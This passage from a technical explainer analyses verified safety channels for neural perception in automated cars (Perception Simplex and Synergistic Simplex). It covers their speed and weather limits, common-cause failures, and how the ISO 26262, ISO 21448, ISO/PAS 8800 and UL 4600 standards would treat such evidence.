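However, the guarantee covers only obstacles that the neural system misses. Suppose a deer jumps in front of the car. If the network fails to detect it, the safety channel brakes. Once the network detects it, the safety channel releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that hitting a deer may be better than causing a worse collision with other traffic, and the safety channel has no way to compare the two. The same rule means that the safety channel won't brake if the neural system detects a pedestrian but its planner doesn't act on the detection. A network that detected the pedestrian in every other frame could presumably switch the emergency brake on and off.

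They tested the design in a simulator with a vehicle in the car's path. The car started at 5 to 40 metres per second and 10 to 100 metres away, and they ran each combination ten times in three versions:

- the neural system drove alone;
- the car braked fully from the first moment, as the best possible response;
- the safety channel was active, and they made the neural system miss the vehicle.

There were 2,400 runs in total. The rear of the vehicle was 0.75 metres high, and the calculated speed limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). That limit corresponds to a detection range of only about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 metres. The simulated lidar had 32 beams over 41 degrees, whereas the Waymo lidar has 64 beams over 20 degrees.

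Below the limit, the safety channel did as well as immediate braking. In both cases, the car crashed only when it started too close to stop, for example at 15 metres per second from 10 metres away. Above the limit, the safety channel had more collisions than immediate braking, as expected. It still prevented some collisions, partly because it often detected the vehicle from further away than the straight line guarantees, and partly because false alarms made it brake early.

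The limit of 17.71 metres per second assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds. In the same study, the safety channel's measured computing times reached 0.038 seconds for detection and 0.010 seconds for the decision. Including both times lowers the limit to about 17.4 metres per second, and a possible 0.1-second wait for the next lidar scan lowers it further to about 16.7. A worst-case guarantee has to include these corrections, even though they are small. The neural system's object detection was slower, taking up to 0.129 seconds.

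### What the guarantee costs

Bad weather shortens the lidar's range, because particles in the air absorb and scatter the beams. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A lidar with a range of 100 metres would then reach 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. In the worked example, the car would have to slow to 30 km/h in haze. In dense fog there would be no guarantee at any speed, because the proof needs a ground point in front of the obstacle, and the simulated lidar's lowest beam hits the road 3.9 metres away, beyond the 1-metre range. Fog can also reflect a beam early, so that the lidar detects an object that isn't there.

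A larger gap is that the theorem covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, not oncoming or crossing ones. The car in the worked example takes 5.5 seconds to stop from 108 km/h. An oncoming vehicle at 54 km/h travels 82.5 metres in that time, so the safety channel would have to detect it more than 170 metres away, well beyond the range of both lidars. Even a car that brakes in time can still be hit from the side. The guarantee suits a motorway with separated carriageways much better than a city junction.

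The safety channel can only brake to a stop. It can't steer around a box in the road, even if the next lane is empty. Above the speed limit, braking still makes a collision less severe, but on a fast road it may cause a rear-end collision.

False alarms also cause unnecessary braking. In one test, the simulated car passed a vehicle in the next lane with both systems working normally. The safety channel caused some brief braking but hardly affected the car's speed, because the neural system had usually detected the vehicle too and there was nothing to correct.

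The safety channel disrupted driving much more when the neural system missed a harmless obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing an obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's own, and making the neural system miss it. The car completed all ten runs without a collision using the neural system alone, but only one with Perception Simplex. The experiment ended each run at the first full stop, so these figures don't show whether the car could have continued afterwards. The safety channel had no lane information, so it treated the obstacle as if it were in the car's way. The 2026 design takes lane positions from the neural system, which raised the number of completed runs to seven but made the verified channel depend on an unverified output.

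## Independence between channels and what safety standards accept

A safety channel helps only if it works when the neural system fails. The proof behind Perception Simplex shows that the channel detects obstacles whenever its constraints hold, so it fails mainly when something violates them, such as fog or a blocked lidar. The same conditions often disturb the neural system too.

### One blocked sensor

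Suppose a neural system and a safety channel each miss 1,000 pedestrians in a million encounters. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian about once in a million encounters.

Now suppose both channels depend on one lidar, and dirt blocks it in 100 of the million encounters. Each channel still misses 1,000 pedestrians, 100 because of the dirt and 900 for unrelated reasons. The unrelated misses coincide about 0.8 times in a million, but the dirt adds 100 joint misses.

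| Per million encounters | Neural system misses | Safety channel misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Shared lidar | 1,000 | 1,000 | 101 |
| Shared lidar, no other misses by the safety channel | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Testing each channel separately can't distinguish the first two rows. In the last row, a proof has eliminated every miss by the safety channel except those due to dirt, yet the joint rate has fallen by less than 1%. A sensor check that recognised 90 of the 100 blockages in time to stop the car would reduce the joint rate to about 10. To show by direct measurement that the joint rate is below one in a million, engineers need about three million independent encounters without a joint miss, by the 3/n rule.

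ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another's. One of the standard's examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and shuts down if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in a similar way, the difference stays small and the system keeps running. The earlier cross-checking example had the same problem when the camera and lidar both reported 41 metres.

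Using different kinds of sensors helps when the cause of a failure affects only one kind. For instance, a low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes causes that this diversity does not protect against. Software faults can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and calibration faults can shift positions while every sensor appears to be working normally.

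*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example from outside perception: a car is supposed to brake to a stop if its steering control fails, but on a slippery road the brakes may be impaired too. The paper argues that technical measures can often remove common causes of hardware and software faults. For performance insufficiencies, where nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the conditions, engineers can often reduce common causes but not eliminate them.

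*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) proposes two sensing subsystems that can each drive the car alone. It considers how likely two such subsystems, each only as good as a human, are to fail together. Multiplying their failure rates gives this probability only if the failures are independent, and the paper treats independence as a feature of the design without proving it.

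*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined the assumption that channels err independently, using neural networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions. Its preliminary conclusion is that independent errors can't be assumed, even when the networks receive different data. Two views of a digit probably have more in common than a camera image and a lidar scan, so the result doesn't apply directly to cars.

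### Sending constraints back to the planner

Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 successor to Perception Simplex, adds two links between the neural system and the safety channel. The first gives the neural system a chance to correct an unsafe plan before the safety channel brakes:

1. The neural system proposes an action.
2. The safety channel checks the action against its constraints, such as the positions of obstacles. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
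3. If the action fails, the safety channel sends the constraints to the planner, which computes a new action.
4. The safety channel checks the new action. The car carries it out if it passes and otherwise brakes.

Perception Simplex is the special case in which the new action is always to brake. Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns a safe action under three assumptions:

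- **Sound check:** every action that passes the check is safe. The check may also reject some safe actions.
- **Available fallback:** there is a set of states in which the safety channel always has a safe action, and that action keeps the vehicle inside the set. The vehicle starts in this set.
- **Valid conditions:** the safety software's own constraints, such as those on the lidar, hold at the moment of the decision.

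The proof shows that each of the three actions the procedure can return is safe. The original proposal and the recomputed action are returned only if they pass the check, so they are safe by the first assumption. The fallback is safe by the second assumption. The proof uses no property of the planner, so the planner can be any neural network, even one that ignores the constraints it receives.

The theorem covers a single decision. It applies again at the next step only if the vehicle still has a safe fallback, and the second assumption ensures this only after the vehicle has taken the fallback action. Suppose the check tested only whether the car would avoid a collision for the next tenth of a second. The car from the braking example, which travels at 15 metres per second and needs 15 metres to stop, could be 16 metres from an obstacle, keep its speed and still pass the check. A tenth of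 a second later it would be 14.5 metres away and unable to stop in time. Sha's version of the check prevents this by accepting a command only if the simple controller could still recover afterwards.

The proof also treats the vehicle's state as fixed while the planner recomputes. If recomputing takes 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 3 metres, so the safety channel has to start the recomputation early enough to allow for that distance.

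### Using lane boundaries in the safety channel

The second link runs in the opposite direction. The safety channel uses the neural system's lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle that the neural system has missed. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

Bansal and colleagues represent the driving system as a graph to work out when a verified channel may rely on an unverified output in this way. Each node is a function, such as lane detection, that either works or is faulty. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first, and a fault spreads along the arrow with some probability. The graph has no loops, and every path ends at the same node, such as the planner.

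Whether the safety channel may use a function's output depends on how the function relates to the neural obstacle detector:

| Type of function | Relation to the neural obstacle detector | May the safety channel use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No path connects them in either direction | Yes |
| Upstream | The detector depends on the function | No |
| Downstream | The function depends on the detector | Excluded, left for future work |

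Lane detection counts as independent. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault spreads directly to the planner, f₂ the probability that an obstacle detection fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault spreads to the safety channel. The probability that a fault reaches the planner is then:

| Faulty function | Neural system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
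| Lane detector | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Obstacle detector | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The theorem keeps the zero in the second row because, if the lane detector works, the safety channel has the right lanes and catches the missed obstacle. This holds only if the geometric detector has no faults of its own, although Bansal and colleagues say they drop the assumption of a fault-free safety channel here.

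If both neural functions are faulty, the new design is worse than Perception Simplex but no worse than the neural system alone. With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, the probabilities in the last row are 65%, 30% and 44%.

Suppose an upstream function in the neural system filters noise out of the lidar data before the detector looks for obstacles. If the filter deletes the points on a pedestrian, the neural detector misses the pedestrian. In Perception Simplex, the safety channel doesn't use the filter, so it can still brake. If it used the filtered data, the same fault could make both detectors miss the pedestrian, and the probability of this shared failure would no longer be zero.

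If the downstream function is the planner, feeding its output into the safety channel would create a loop, because the safety channel also influences the planner. The theorem doesn't cover graphs with loops.

This definition of independence allows a common cause of failure. Lane detection and obstacle detection can both depend on the same sensor or backbone even if no path leads from one to the other, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the two use the same sensor inputs. If a shared backbone fails in poor light, the fault can reach the safety channel through the lane detector, which is the same kind of route that led to upstream functions being ruled out. The theorem remains true because its guarantee assumes correct lane detection, but it doesn't protect against this fault.

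Bansal and colleagues compare lane detection to the brakes, since a car needs both to work whether or not it has a safety channel. Even with a safety channel, a car with wrong lane boundaries might drift into oncoming traffic. This argument is reasonable for a lasting error, but a brief error might hardly affect the steering and still place a pedestrian in the wrong lane. If the neural detector also missed that pedestrian, Perception Simplex would brake, while the new design might only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but they don't measure how often lane detection and the neural detector fail together.

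### What the two links gain

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the neural system alone crashed in all ten runs. Both safety designs avoided every crash but stopped the car each time, which ended the run. The lane link improved results in the next-lane test from the previous section, raising completed runs from one to seven. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either safety design and 10.5 seconds with the neural system alone.

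This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but all the runs repeated one scene in clear daylight. The tests also assumed correct lane detection, so they don't show what happens when both neural functions fail.

TransFuser++ can't accept outside constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the replanning link separately, with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%), because the planner sometimes started a lane change before the safety channel needed to brake. They didn't run Perception Simplex in nuPlan, so the 74% doesn't measure an improvement over it. They also haven't yet tested both links in one system. Their evaluation assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, so it doesn't cover the blocked lidar.

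### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. It grades the strictness of the requirements on a component using four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Decomposition lets engineers place redundant safety requirements on two components and lower the level of those requirements, provided the components are sufficiently independent. In a car with a safety channel, engineers would want the verified detector to carry the strict requirement. The neural system would then need only ordinary quality management, which isn't an ASIL.

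Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines independence as the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement. Dependent failures include both common-cause and cascading failures. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), redundant requirements keep the original ASIL if they are not sufficiently independent. If a shared lidar ruled out independence, the neural system would have to meet that level. Decomposition does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures.

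The lane link in Synergistic Simplex creates a route for cascading failures. Bansal and colleagues say certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable neural outputs, and they present their theorem as a way around this restriction. An assessor applying the decomposition rule strictly would probably still want the lane detector to meet the safety channel's level.

A network can miss a pedestrian in dark clothing even when all the hardware works and the code runs as written. ISO states in the scope of Part 9, which contains the rules on decomposition, that the document doesn't address nominal performance (how well a system works when nothing is broken). Decomposition alone therefore can't justify using a network that sometimes misses pedestrians.

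### Evidence for systems that are not broken

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers such misses. It concerns hazards from inadequate specification or performance, and excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. For example, ISO 26262 covers a camera frame frozen by a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers poor detection of dark clothing. ISO 21448 also applies if the specification is inadequate because nobody specified how the car should treat a person on a scooter.

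ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It states that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. Developers have to build an assurance argument for each project, using evidence about the data, the tests, the safety analysis and the system's behaviour after release. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs its own assurance argument. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, along with ISO 21448 and Part 9 of ISO 26262.

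*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for higher levels of automation and recommends adding two standards, one of which is UL 4600. UL 4600 applies to products that operate without human supervision, and it requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

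UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that ANSI/UL 4600 lists topics a safety case must address but sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard also doesn't require any particular technology, so developers can use a formal proof as evidence, but it doesn't determine whether that proof is enough. An independent assessor, who may work for the developer's company, mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors.

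The scope published by ANSI describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. The scope includes physical attacks, such as damage to sensors. The evaluation of Synergistic Simplex assumes that every sensor works, so a car that uses it would need separate evidence about such damage.

### Which claims the proofs could support

The methods from earlier sections would support different claims in a safety case:

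| Evidence | Claim it could support | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer proof | For features in the verified set, the network never steers far left when the classifier reports a right bend | Road images have features in the set, and the classifier recognises right bends |
| Runtime monitor | An alarm occurs whenever the features leave the verified set | The car can respond safely in time, and false alarms are rare enough |
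| Verified obstacle detector | Below the speed limit, the car stops for stationary obstacles of the required height that the neural system misses | The lidar's constraints hold, the code matches the algorithm, and the brakes work |

The last-layer proof doesn't fit decomposition, because the backbone and the last layers work in sequence. If the backbone misses a pedestrian, the last layers can't detect the pedestrian independently. The proof is better suited as evidence about one part of an AI system in an ISO/PAS 8800 argument.

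A box monitor is ordinary code, so engineers can develop it to a required integrity level. But it takes its input from the backbone whose failures it is meant to detect, so it would be hard to present as an independent channel. A learned monitor that uses the same features has this problem too.

The verified obstacle detector is the best candidate for decomposition because it can work without the neural system's features. Engineers would still have to analyse everything the two channels share, including the lidar, its calibration and the clock. In the blocked-lidar example, dirt caused almost all the joint misses, so evidence that the car can detect a blocked lidar would strengthen the safety case more than a stronger theorem about the detector.
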